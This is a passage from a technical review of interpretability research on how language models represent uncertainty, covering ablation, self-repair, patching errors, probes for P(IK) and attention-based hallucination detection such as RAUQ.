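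Gong and colleagues then tested whether a researcher could find the eight backups among the model's other 141 heads. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone separated backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.60. The best gradient-based score taken from the intact model reached 0.67, and one taken after removing the three name-copying heads reached 0.77. Their method ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name-copying heads removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It reached 0.94, and a gradient-based version of the same comparison did about as well. To rule out a general response to damage, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the original three in damage and depth. Removing those sets instead gave an AUROC of 0.40. The method takes relatively little compute because the number of runs grows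 with the number of heads, not the number of pairs, but the researcher must already know which heads to remove first.

Heads may be more redundant in larger models. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how two open research models from the Pythia family separate the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between the word's vectors in two sentences predicted human ratings of how related the meanings were. In the model with 14 million parameters and 24 heads, they disabled two heads that attend strongly to the clue word ("marinated" or "friendly" in this example). This removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's original score than disabling two other heads in the same layer. In the model with 410 million parameters and 384 heads, the difference averaged under one point across layers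 and vanished in the layer that did best on the task. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's heads overlap in function. They also concede that the six heads they chose in the larger model may not be the ones most involved in these sentences.

### Self-repair

Backup heads are one form of self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They resample-ablated one head at a time on ordinary text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. For each head, they averaged over the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct contribution to that logit was largest. Self-repair is the difference between what happened to the logit and what the head's own contribution predicted:

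$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In every model, many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the token better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation result by a fixed factor.

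Part of it comes from normalisation. In Pythia models, nothing except the final normalisation follows the heads of the last layer, yet even those heads showed self-repair. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. With $S$ for the scale before ablation and $S'$ for the scale after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

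Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's contribution falls by 0.5 and the normalisation scale shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. The effect matters particularly for entropy, because scaling up all the logits widens the gaps between them and sharpens the next-token distribution. Ablating a head that is irrelevant to the answer can therefore still make the model look more certain.

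Some MLP neurons also contribute to self-repair by cancelling part of what a head adds. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama 7B, the neuron that cancelled the most offset 10 per cent of the head's contribution in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons involved varied with the prompt.

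Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with another that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. The experimenters moved these neurons' values in steps from their normal level towards their level on the partner statement, and measured how the contribution $E$ of 81 later neurons and other directions changed. For 68 of them, it followed a straight line:

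$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal value, −1 at the partner's value and 0 halfway between. If a component switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. A straight line with negative $\gamma$ means that the component already opposes the signal in the intact model, and that ablation removes what it was opposing. Of the 68, 52 opposed the signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. We can infer little about the models as a whole from this ratio, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked. That figure is a share of the change in later components, whereas the earlier 30 per cent is a share of the ablated head's own contribution, so the two don't directly contradict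 each other.

Backup heads don't fit the simplest version of this account, in which each counterweight responds directly to the head it opposes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. Heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, as counterweights would, and the net contribution of backup heads grew. But cutting only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce that growth, so the change that triggers the backup heads must reach them by another route.

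None of these experiments measured uncertainty. But they give a reason to record what later components contribute with and without the ablated head, because two large changes may cancel out and leave the output unchanged. Holding the later components or the normalisation scale at their original values then shows how much each compensates for the ablation.

### General damage and random heads

An ablation can also produce too large an effect. Take the head from the previous section whose contribution averages 5.9 on questions the model gets right and 5.0 on questions it gets wrong. Ahmad and colleagues use a scale that puts the average right answer at 1, the average wrong answer at −1 and the midpoint, 5.45, at 0. Zero ablation moves the head to −5.45 / 0.45, or about −12, which is roughly twelve times as far from the midpoint as the average wrong answer. If the model then says "I'm not sure"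 to everything, the head may have carried uncertainty, or the ablation may simply have broken something.

Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation for this reason. In one Pythia head they examined closely, zero ablation shrank the normalisation scale on all the selected tokens, while resample ablation shrank it on about 91 per cent of them. Milder replacements reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a resampled output comes from a different text than the one the other heads are processing.

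The usual control is to repeat the ablation on random heads from the same layer. For example, if removing a suspected uncertainty head raises next-token entropy by 0.40 bits and removing other heads raises it by 0.05 bits on average, the suspected head has an unusually large effect. If removing the others raises it by 0.35 bits, most of the effect would occur with any ablation at that depth. The control heads should come from the same layer because damage in an early layer passes through more later computation than damage near the end. They should also be replaced in the same way and match the suspected set in number.

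A single random draw of heads isn't enough for a comparison, because random heads differ a lot. If one head is ranked against the other 31 in a layer of 32, an irrelevant head would come first about 3 per cent of the time by chance. The same layer has 4,960 possible sets of three heads, which allows finer comparisons. The suspected heads may also just have larger outputs than the rest, so Gong and colleagues matched their random sets by damage as well as number.

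A control that removes random heads from the same layer can't by itself distinguish a signal shared across the layer from general damage caused by ablation. If all 32 heads carry a small part of the signal, removing random heads will do as much harm as removing the suspected ones, which correctly suggests that the suspected heads do nothing special. But general damage could produce the same result. Measuring an unrelated ability as well helps to separate the two explanations. If removing random heads ruins the ranking of right and wrong answers but leaves grammar and factual recall intact, general damage is a poor explanation.

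### Patching that moves too much

Activation patching can mislead because a head's output contains more than the property under study. Quirke (2026) tested this in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

In Qwen2.5 7B, one head seemed a good candidate for carrying the operation, such as addition or subtraction, in clock-time questions. Zeroing a set of five heads that included it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (units of the natural logarithm), compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the selected heads. After the candidate head was ablated, restoring its normal output over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage.

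Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt about adding times into a matched prompt about subtracting them. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which multiplies the probability by about 3.4. But it rose by more, 1.338, when the source prompt used the same operation as the target, so the first rise doesn't show that the patch transferred addition. The patch had moved general features of the prompt, and answers that merely had the right format also became more likely. Seven other heads or sets of heads passed the same three preliminary tests, and none of them transferred the operation cleanly either.

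These failures don't prove that the heads lack the information. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke also checked the general approach with a vector known to specify a task. Adding it to Qwen's residual stream raised the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task. A head that does carry an operation could also fail the test because the prompt asks for a different one.

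One control for uncertainty is to copy the head's output from another question about which the model is equally unsure. If this changes the stated confidence as much as copying from a question the model can answer, the head is probably carrying the question's topic, a name in it or its style, rather than the model's uncertainty. A second control uses source and target prompts with the same answer but different confidence, so that a change of answer can't explain the effect.

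### How far the gradient estimate can be off

Attribution patching adds its own error, which Zhang and Wang measured in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error of the estimate by the full range of true effects. The table shows this error as a percentage, before and after correction in five small steps.

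| Model | Names task, uncorrected | Names task, corrected | Factual recall, uncorrected | Factual recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 22.3 | 18.0 | 68.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.8 | 2.9 | 41.6 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 6.6 | 51.7 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 3.5 | 53.2 | 48.7 |

Much uncertainty research uses factual questions, so the large errors in the last two columns are a reason for caution. But the errors may come partly from how Zhang and Wang altered the prompts. On the names task, they swapped one name for another, while on factual recall they replaced a token with a random one from the vocabulary. The random replacement is a larger change, and attribution patching is least reliable for large changes.

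This kind of error can remove an important head from the results. On the names task in GPT-2 small, a head that detects repeated names ranks 7th by actual patching. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would miss it. The correction moves it up to 12th.

Correcting every head takes extra computation, so Zhang and Wang first calculate a reliability score. In the notation of the previous section, it is half the size of the second-order term $\delta^{\top} H \delta$ divided by the size of the original estimate:

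$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

The misplaced head scored 1.32, so the neglected term was larger than the estimate. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of components and caught 89 per cent of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large, so a high score is a better reason to check an estimate than to discard it. In GPT-2 small, correcting only the components flagged at a lower threshold of 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the benefit with 28 per cent of the computation.

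### The same head in another training run

Even a correct result may hold for only one set of trained weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small transformer designs from different random starting points, 50 times for each design with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 times for each 12-layer design. For every head in one copy of a model, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention weights on 100 prompts. A similarity of 1 means identical attention patterns.

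In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average similarity of heads across copies was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. This complicates research on uncertainty because the signal that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues traced levels off around the middle layers. The residual stream was more stable across copies than the heads that add to it, but Bali and colleagues had to measure its similarity differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A retrained model may therefore have a closer match for an uncertainty direction in the residual stream than for a particular head, such as head 11 of layer 14.

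Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps shrinking the weights slightly, also made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models, with almost no loss in performance. The study's largest models had only 124 million parameters, and two heads with similar attention patterns may not copy the same information. Still, a claim that a particular kind of head carries uncertainty in general would need testing in at least one retrained copy, which is rarely practical with models of several billion parameters.

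### Testing heads together

Redundancy and interactions both cause trouble because single ablations always leave the rest of the model in place. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) presents COAR, a method for estimating how every component affects a prediction, which researchers have also applied to uncertainty. They ablate a random subset of components, record the output $y$, and repeat this with many other subsets. A linear regression then gives each component a weight:

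$$y \approx b + \sum_h w_h m_h$$

Here $m_h$ is 1 if component $h$ is in place and 0 if it isn't. The two heads at the start of this section have four possible subsets. With max(A, B), the output is 1 unless both heads are missing. It averages 1 when A is present and 0.5 when A is absent, so A gets a weight of 0.5. With the product, the output is 1 only if both heads are present. It averages 0.5 with A and 0 without it, so A again gets 0.5. B gets the same weight as A in both cases, so neither head gets a weight of zero and the weights add up to 100 per cent.

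But two heads that each added half of the signal would also get these weights. Distinguishing the three cases requires adding an interaction term, $w_{AB}\,m_A m_B$, to the regression. Its weight is −1 for the copies, +1 for the product and 0 for the heads that each add half.

The subsets must also be large enough to include both copies. Quirke tried 256 random sets of 32 heads and later 1,024 sets of 8. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so on average the first series would remove any given pair together about 0.24 times and the second about 0.05 times. Both series would therefore miss most redundant pairs. Within a single layer of 32 heads, removing 16 at random removes a given pair about a quarter of the time, but removing so many increases the risk of general damage. With a short list of candidates, a researcher can test every combination. Quirke tested all 31 combinations for sets of five heads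 and found that one head dominated arithmetic in Qwen, while all five contributed to questions about digits in Llama.

Causal head gating, the method of Nam and colleagues described earlier, adjusts a gate on every head at once instead of sampling subsets. It adds one number per head and takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. The results depend strongly on the task. On mathematics, 18 to 38 per cent of heads, depending on the model, counted as facilitating in all ten fits, far more than on syntax. Across all tasks, 84 per cent of heads helped or interfered in at least one fit.

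Nam and colleagues compared the gates with activation patching in Llama 3.2 3B. Heads that patching identified scored significantly higher for facilitation than the other heads. The researchers used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a single fit might have selected a set that left that head out.

A variant of the method fits the gates so that the model keeps one ability and loses another. The experimenters gave the model word tasks such as forming plurals, using either ten examples or an instruction with one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the gates preserved learning from examples and suppressed instruction-following, accuracy on plurals fell from 98 to 92 per cent with examples and from 98 per cent to zero with instructions. Gates fitted to do the opposite separated the abilities less cleanly. Accuracy fell to zero with examples,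 but it also fell from 98 to 21 per cent with instructions. A similar experiment could preserve correct answers while suppressing "I don't know", to test whether recalling a fact and declining to answer depend on different heads.

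## Switching off whole layers to compare uncertainty with factual recall

Before searching for heads that carry uncertainty, it would help to know whether a model computes uncertainty separately or as a by-product of recalling facts. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, studied this in eight open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, then disturbed the model in many places. The probe's output usually changed along with the model's accuracy. In a 2024 workshop abstract, Teplica and colleagues said this would "clearly demonstrate" that the same parts of a model produce both uncertainty and factual recall, but in the published paper they claim only "strong evidence".

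### The probability that "I know"

The measure of uncertainty here is P(IK), short for "probability that I know". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as the chance that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained a model to predict the share that were right. Because they retrained the whole model, the result doesn't show how much of this information it contained before.

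Teplica and colleagues left the model alone and trained only a logistic classifier,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the vector that leaves the last layer at the final token of the question, and $w$ and $b$ are what the classifier learns. They sampled 32 answers per question, so a question with 15 correct answers has a target of 0.47. The resulting probes were useful but far from perfect. On the recall datasets, their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on the two kinds of question, where guessing gives 50 per cent) ranged from 50 to 78 per cent.

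P(IK) could just measure how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different training texts. On 650 questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On 826 questions that only B got right, B's average was 0.48 and A's was 0.41. Each model was only 5 to 7 percentage points more confident than the other on the questions that it alone got right. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) found even less self-knowledge in the stated confidence of 20 leading models. On factual recall, the models ranked questions along roughly the same scale of difficulty and differed mainly in their thresholds for expressing confidence.

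### Shared circuits or separate ones

A circuit is a set of components that work together to perform a task. According to the shared-circuits hypothesis, the circuits that find an answer also produce information about how certain the model is of it. For example, the components that retrieve a singer's birthplace might add a strong vector for one city when the model has the fact, and weak vectors for several cities when it doesn't. A probe could then detect uncertainty from these vectors.

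The rival hypothesis is that separate circuits produce the uncertainty signal. They might clean up noisy signals left over from answering, or compute something of their own, such as whether the singer's name is familiar. If so, disturbing some parts of the model should change the probe's output but not the answer, or the reverse. If the circuits are shared, the two should change together wherever the disturbance is.

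### Restoring one location at a time

The most precise of the three experiments uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The questions came from CounterFact, a collection of facts about named subjects, and included "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" Teplica and colleagues set the vectors of the name's tokens to zero before the first layer, so that the model had no information about who the question concerned. They then put back the original values at one layer and one token position, and recorded the probability $m$ of the correct first token and the probe's output $p$. Their prediction was that each restoration would recover the same fraction of both:

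$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose zeroing the name lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.3 and $m$ from 0.8 to 0.1. If a restoration brings $p$ halfway back, to 0.6, $m$ should also come halfway back, to 0.45.

They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. $R^2$ can also be negative here because they did not fit the predictions to the data. To test whether a score could be due to chance, they shuffled the results among locations 1,000 times and compared the real $R^2$ with the shuffled ones. The real $R^2$ was above 0.6 in most cases, and it was better than chance at the 5 per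 cent level for 403 of 414 model-question pairs.

The important locations formed two clusters, one at the name's tokens in early layers and one at the last token in later layers. We would expect this pattern if heads carry information about the subject from its name to the end of the question, but any other property of the subject would have to take a similar route. For example, a probe for whether the subject is a company would also lose its information when the name disappears and regain it from restorations along the route. The experiment therefore shows that the answer and the uncertainty depend on information that travels by much the same path, but it does not show that one circuit computes both.

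One exception was the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?", whose correct answer is "Google". Restoring the token "Google" lowered the probability of that answer below its level with the whole name missing, but raised the probe's confidence. This pattern was common when the question contained its own answer. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model may have heads that suppress the copying of words from the prompt, like some that earlier work found in GPT-2 small. Such heads would affect the answer without affecting the uncertainty signal in the same way.

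They also noticed that heads in different layers often carried the two kinds of information to the last token. They take such small discrepancies as a sign that the probe uses the question-answering circuits directly. At the level of individual heads, however, the observation suggests that the probe and question answering often rely on different heads.

When asked which instrument Terence Blanchard plays, the models in the paper's examples were sure of a wrong answer, but such confident errors hardly appear in these results. Teplica and colleagues excluded every question where the correct token had a probability of 0.05 or less in the undisturbed run, because it had almost no probability to lose. That removed 386 of the 800 pairs they started with. In some of the excluded cases, the probe seemed to follow the path of the model's preferred wrong answer. If that holds generally, the probe partly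 measures how firmly the model has settled on an answer, right or wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the confidence that models express in words. Signals of commitment and correctness would differ most on confident errors, so leaving them out may make the match between $m$ and $p$ look closer than it is.

### Removing attention and MLP sublayers

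The other two experiments zero-ablate whole sublayers, meaning either all of a layer's attention heads at once or its entire MLP block. Here $m$ is the model's accuracy over a dataset and $p$ is the probe's average output. The datasets are two collections of open questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and ARC. ARC is split into two parts.

In the leave-one-out experiment, they removed one sublayer at a time and predicted that accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's output changed:

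$$m_{\text{clean}} - \hat m_{\text{ablated}} = |\,p_{\text{ablated}} - p_{\text{clean}}\,|$$

The test uses the absolute value because severe damage sometimes raises the probe's output. This makes the test lenient. If removing a layer cut accuracy by 0.4 and raised the probe's output by 0.4, the prediction would count as perfect, even though the model would look more confident while being wrong more often.

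The last experiment used COAR, the regression method described earlier. In each of 2,000 trials, every sublayer had a 20 per cent chance of being removed, so a 32-layer model lost about 13 of its 64 sublayers per trial. The regression gives every sublayer one weight for its effect on accuracy and another for its effect on the probe. $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the two sets of weights.

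| Model | Tracing: questions that beat chance | Leave-one-out: $R^2$ across datasets | COAR: $R^2$ across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55 of 55 | 0.10 to 0.66 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51 of 51 | −0.29 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51 of 54 | −0.78 to 0.84 | 0.20 to 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 45 of 49 | −0.81 to 0.61 | 0.31 to 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53 of 54 | 0.23 to 0.93 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
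| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 51 of 53 | −0.11 to 0.71 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 47 of 48 | 0.46 to 0.81 | 0.18 to 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 50 of 50 | 0.26 to 0.71 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

The leave-one-out predictions beat chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, and the COAR weights did so in 31 of 32. The strength of the agreement is less impressive, with a median $R^2$ for leave-one-out of about 0.5 according to the values on the paper's plots, or 0.33 according to its text. For COAR the median is only 0.20, so a sublayer's importance to the probe explains about a fifth of the variation in its importance to accuracy. Noise explains some of this weak agreement, because in all but one combination the COAR regression itself explained less than a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

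In six leave-one-out combinations, all on WebQuestions or MMLU, $R^2$ is negative, though all six are well above chance. This can happen when the prediction ranks the layers correctly but gets the size of the effects wrong. If removing three layers lowers accuracy by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and lowers the probe's output by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the order is perfect but $R^2$ is −27. Grading errors may have contributed on WebQuestions, where automatic grading agreed with a human on only 86 of 100 answers, compared with 98 on TriviaQA.

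### General damage again

Beating shuffled layers is weak evidence of a circuit for uncertainty if some layers are more fragile than others. Teplica and colleagues note that removing an early or late MLP block sometimes ruins a model's ability to produce coherent language. Accuracy then collapses, and the probe receives a vector unlike any it was trained on. A few such layers could produce a strong correlation between $m$ and $p$ even without a circuit for uncertainty. Teplica and colleagues shuffled attention and MLP sublayers separately, which rules out the explanation that one type matters more than the other, but not that some depths matter more than others.

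A high leave-one-out $R^2$ doesn't require a probe that separates known from unknown questions well. For Llama 2 13B on the larger part of ARC, the probe's balanced accuracy was 50.1 per cent, no better than guessing, yet this combination had one of the best leave-one-out results, with an $R^2$ of 0.84. The probe may still have ranked the questions sensibly while rating nearly all of them as known, which would also give a balanced accuracy near 50 per cent.

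Simple arithmetic gave similar results to factual recall. In tests with four models on problems with two to four digits, the leave-one-out prediction beat chance in 11 of 12 cases. This could mean that circuits are shared in arithmetic too, or that any task would show the pattern.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters for the heads and MLP blocks that mattered most to each of six tasks, including addition, the task with John and Mary, and ARC. They then removed the components found for one task and tested the model on all six. On average, a task lost only 0.7 percentage points more accuracy from removing its own components than from removing another task's, or 5.4 points with a different method of selecting them. When they repeated the search with individual MLP neurons, the difference rose to between 27 and 29 points.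 In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components mattered to all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

Addition and science questions also appear to share mechanisms at the level of whole blocks. Two tasks with little in common would probably pass much of the sublayer test in *SCIURus*, so passing it is weak evidence of a special connection between uncertainty and recall.

### Whether the probe had to follow accuracy

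Teplica and colleagues trained the probe to predict accuracy, but that doesn't explain the whole result. Training made the probe agree with accuracy across questions in the intact model. Its weights then stayed fixed, and nothing in the training made it agree with accuracy across damaged versions of the model. If the probe had learned only that famous names make easy questions, removing a layer that retrieves facts might have cut accuracy from 65 to 20 per cent while the probe, still detecting the famous names, stayed at 65. The researchers could have found such a gap, but mostly they didn't. In 27 of the 38 leave-one-out combinations, even the simple prediction that accuracy after ablation equals the probe's average output beat chance.

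Using the last layer makes agreement much easier, though. The probe takes as input the same vector that the unembedding uses to compute the first token of the answer, so any disturbance must pass through that vector to affect either one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that the entropy at the first token separates right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer. A last-layer probe could therefore do fairly well just by estimating how strongly the vector favours one token. Any ablation that makes the vector favour one token less strongly would then lower both the probe's output and the probability of the right answer.

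A probe in the middle of the stack would behave differently. The signal that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured was already near its best there. Such a probe depends only on the layers before it, so removing a later layer could reduce the model's accuracy but could not change the probe's output. How far uncertainty and recall seem to share circuits therefore depends partly on where the probe is.

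The design lacks a second probe, trained on the same last-layer vector to predict something unrelated to correctness, such as whether the question is about a person. If switching off the same layers changed this probe's output just as much, the agreement between $m$ and $p$ would mostly reflect damage to the vector. The case for shared circuits would be considerably stronger if the probe's output changed at different layers.

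### From sublayers to heads

Even a perfect match between sublayers wouldn't show which heads are responsible. In a layer of 32 heads, one head might bring the birthplace to the last token while another brings a signal that the name is unfamiliar. Ablating the layer's attention would remove both, so accuracy and the probe's output would change together, and this would count as support for shared circuits even though the heads are different. Removing all the heads at once also can't show whether one head carries the uncertainty signal or several hold separate parts of it, hold copies of it or produce it by interacting, though it does keep copies within the layer from compensating for each other. In causal tracing, Teplica and colleagues restored the residual stream or the output of an MLP block, never the output of the attention heads alone, so that experiment doesn't identify heads either.

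If the shared-circuits hypothesis is right, a search for uncertainty heads may mostly find recall heads. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes two heads in Gemma 2 2B, head 5 of layer 18 and head 3 of layer 20, that extract facts about a named person or thing. Both attend more to a name when the model can recall facts about it, so a researcher who ranked heads by how well their attention predicts uncertainty would probably select them. Ablating them might well lower the model's confidence, but the model would also fail to recall the facts. Strengthening them would be a poor way to make the model express uncertainty.

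The same work also offers some support for separate mechanisms for uncertainty and factual recall. It identifies directions in the residual stream that indicate whether the model recognises a name. Changing the model's state along these directions affected both the attention of the fact-extracting heads and whether the model declined to answer. Recognition may therefore come before recall and help control it. If so, a head that brings the recognition signal to the last token would be a better candidate for an uncertainty head than one that brings the fact. A researcher could tell the two kinds of head apart by ablating each one while requiring the model to answer every question. Removing a recall head should change the answers, while removing a head that carries only recognition should change the model's confidence but leave most answers the same.

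Other heads may act on uncertainty without producing it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) proposes that confidence forms as the model works out its answer, and that a later step compares it with a threshold to decide whether to answer or abstain. A head involved only in that later step could change how often the model says "I don't know" with little effect on P(IK) or the accuracy of its answers. Teplica and colleagues measured neither refusals nor stated confidence, so their experiments would have missed such a head.

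## Reading uncertainty from attention weights: a few heads or many

Ablating whole sublayers can't show which heads are involved, so other researchers have examined the heads one at a time. The method that takes the least compute is to record the attention weights, which the model computes anyway, and look for heads whose weights differ between right and wrong answers. Two studies that did this seem to disagree about how many heads matter. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* that a small number of heads attend differently when the model makes a mistake. Van Dijk trained a probe on the weights of every head and found that it worked just as well without the 50 most useful heads.

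In both studies the uncertainty signal is anything that predicts whether an answer is correct. Neither asks the models how confident they are.

### Attention to the preceding token

Vazhentsev and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the portrait of Henry VIII. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer included a falcon. For each token of the answer, they recorded how much attention weight each head in layer 29 gave to the preceding token. Most heads gave it little weight throughout. The 25th head gave it a lot, except at "falcon", where the weight fell sharply.

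This example alone is weak evidence. "Falcon" is also where the answer has to supply a fact, and the weight might have fallen just as far at "dagger". The researchers then compared whole answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. They ranked the answers by automatically comparing them with reference answers, took the 10 best and 10 worst, and averaged each head's weight on the preceding token over each whole answer. Some heads in layers 23 and 29 consistently put more weight on that token in the good answers.

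The difference was clear in the head with the highest average weight, but averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hid it. The difference was smaller for the weight on the token two places back, and it almost disappeared for tokens further back than that.

Averaging across heads would obscure the difference even if the other heads' weights stayed the same. Suppose one head's weight is 0.6 in correct answers and 0.4 in wrong ones, while the other 31 heads stay at 0.05. That head's weight falls by a third, but the layer's average falls only from 0.067 to 0.061, or 9 per cent.

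Heads can also cancel each other out when their weights are averaged over a layer. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) had Mistral 7B Instruct write biographies and used GPT-4o to label the claims in them as true or false. For each head, they calculated the correlation between its weight on the preceding token and whether the current token belonged to a false claim. Most heads had a negligible correlation, but some had a moderate one. Some of these moderate correlations were negative, as in the falcon example, and others were positive, meaning that the head attended more to the preceding token in false claims.

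This result supports the idea that only some heads carry the pattern, although it isn't fully independent because several researchers worked on both papers. The correlations could also partly reflect the kind of word. False claims in a biography may contain more dates and prize counts than true ones, and a head may attend to the preceding token differently inside a number.

### One head per layer and a running score

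Vazhentsev and colleagues turned the pattern into an error detector called RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), which needs no training. For an answer of $N$ tokens, it picks the head in each layer $l$ with the highest average weight on the preceding token:

$$h_l = \arg\max_{h} \; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} a^{(l,h)}_{i,i-1}$$

Here $a^{(l,h)}_{i,i-1}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives from token $i$ to token $i-1$. RAUQ then assigns each token a confidence $c_i$, which combines the token's probability $p_i$ with the confidence of the token before it:

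$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

The second term accounts for cases where a model assigns high probability to a token only because it has already generated an uncertain one. For base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, $\alpha$ is 0.2.

Take an invented answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The selected head's weight on the preceding token either stays at 0.5 or drops to 0.1 at the last token:

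| Token | Probability | Steady weight | Confidence | Dropping weight | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | none | 0.90 | none | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

For example, the second token's confidence is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.52. The layer's uncertainty is the average of $-\log c_i$, which is 0.57 with the steady weight and 0.76 with the drop. Averaging $-\log p_i$ instead gives 0.14 in both cases. That average ranks answers in the same order as perplexity, a standard measure based only on token probabilities.

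RAUQ's final score is the highest uncertainty from any layer in the middle third of the model (layers 10 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B). The falcon example comes from layer 29, which is outside that range.

The formula also makes long answers look less certain, even when every token has probability 1. If the attention weight is always 0.5, the confidences for such an answer are 1, 0.6, 0.44 and so on. A one-token answer then has an uncertainty of 0, and a three-token answer has an uncertainty of 0.44.

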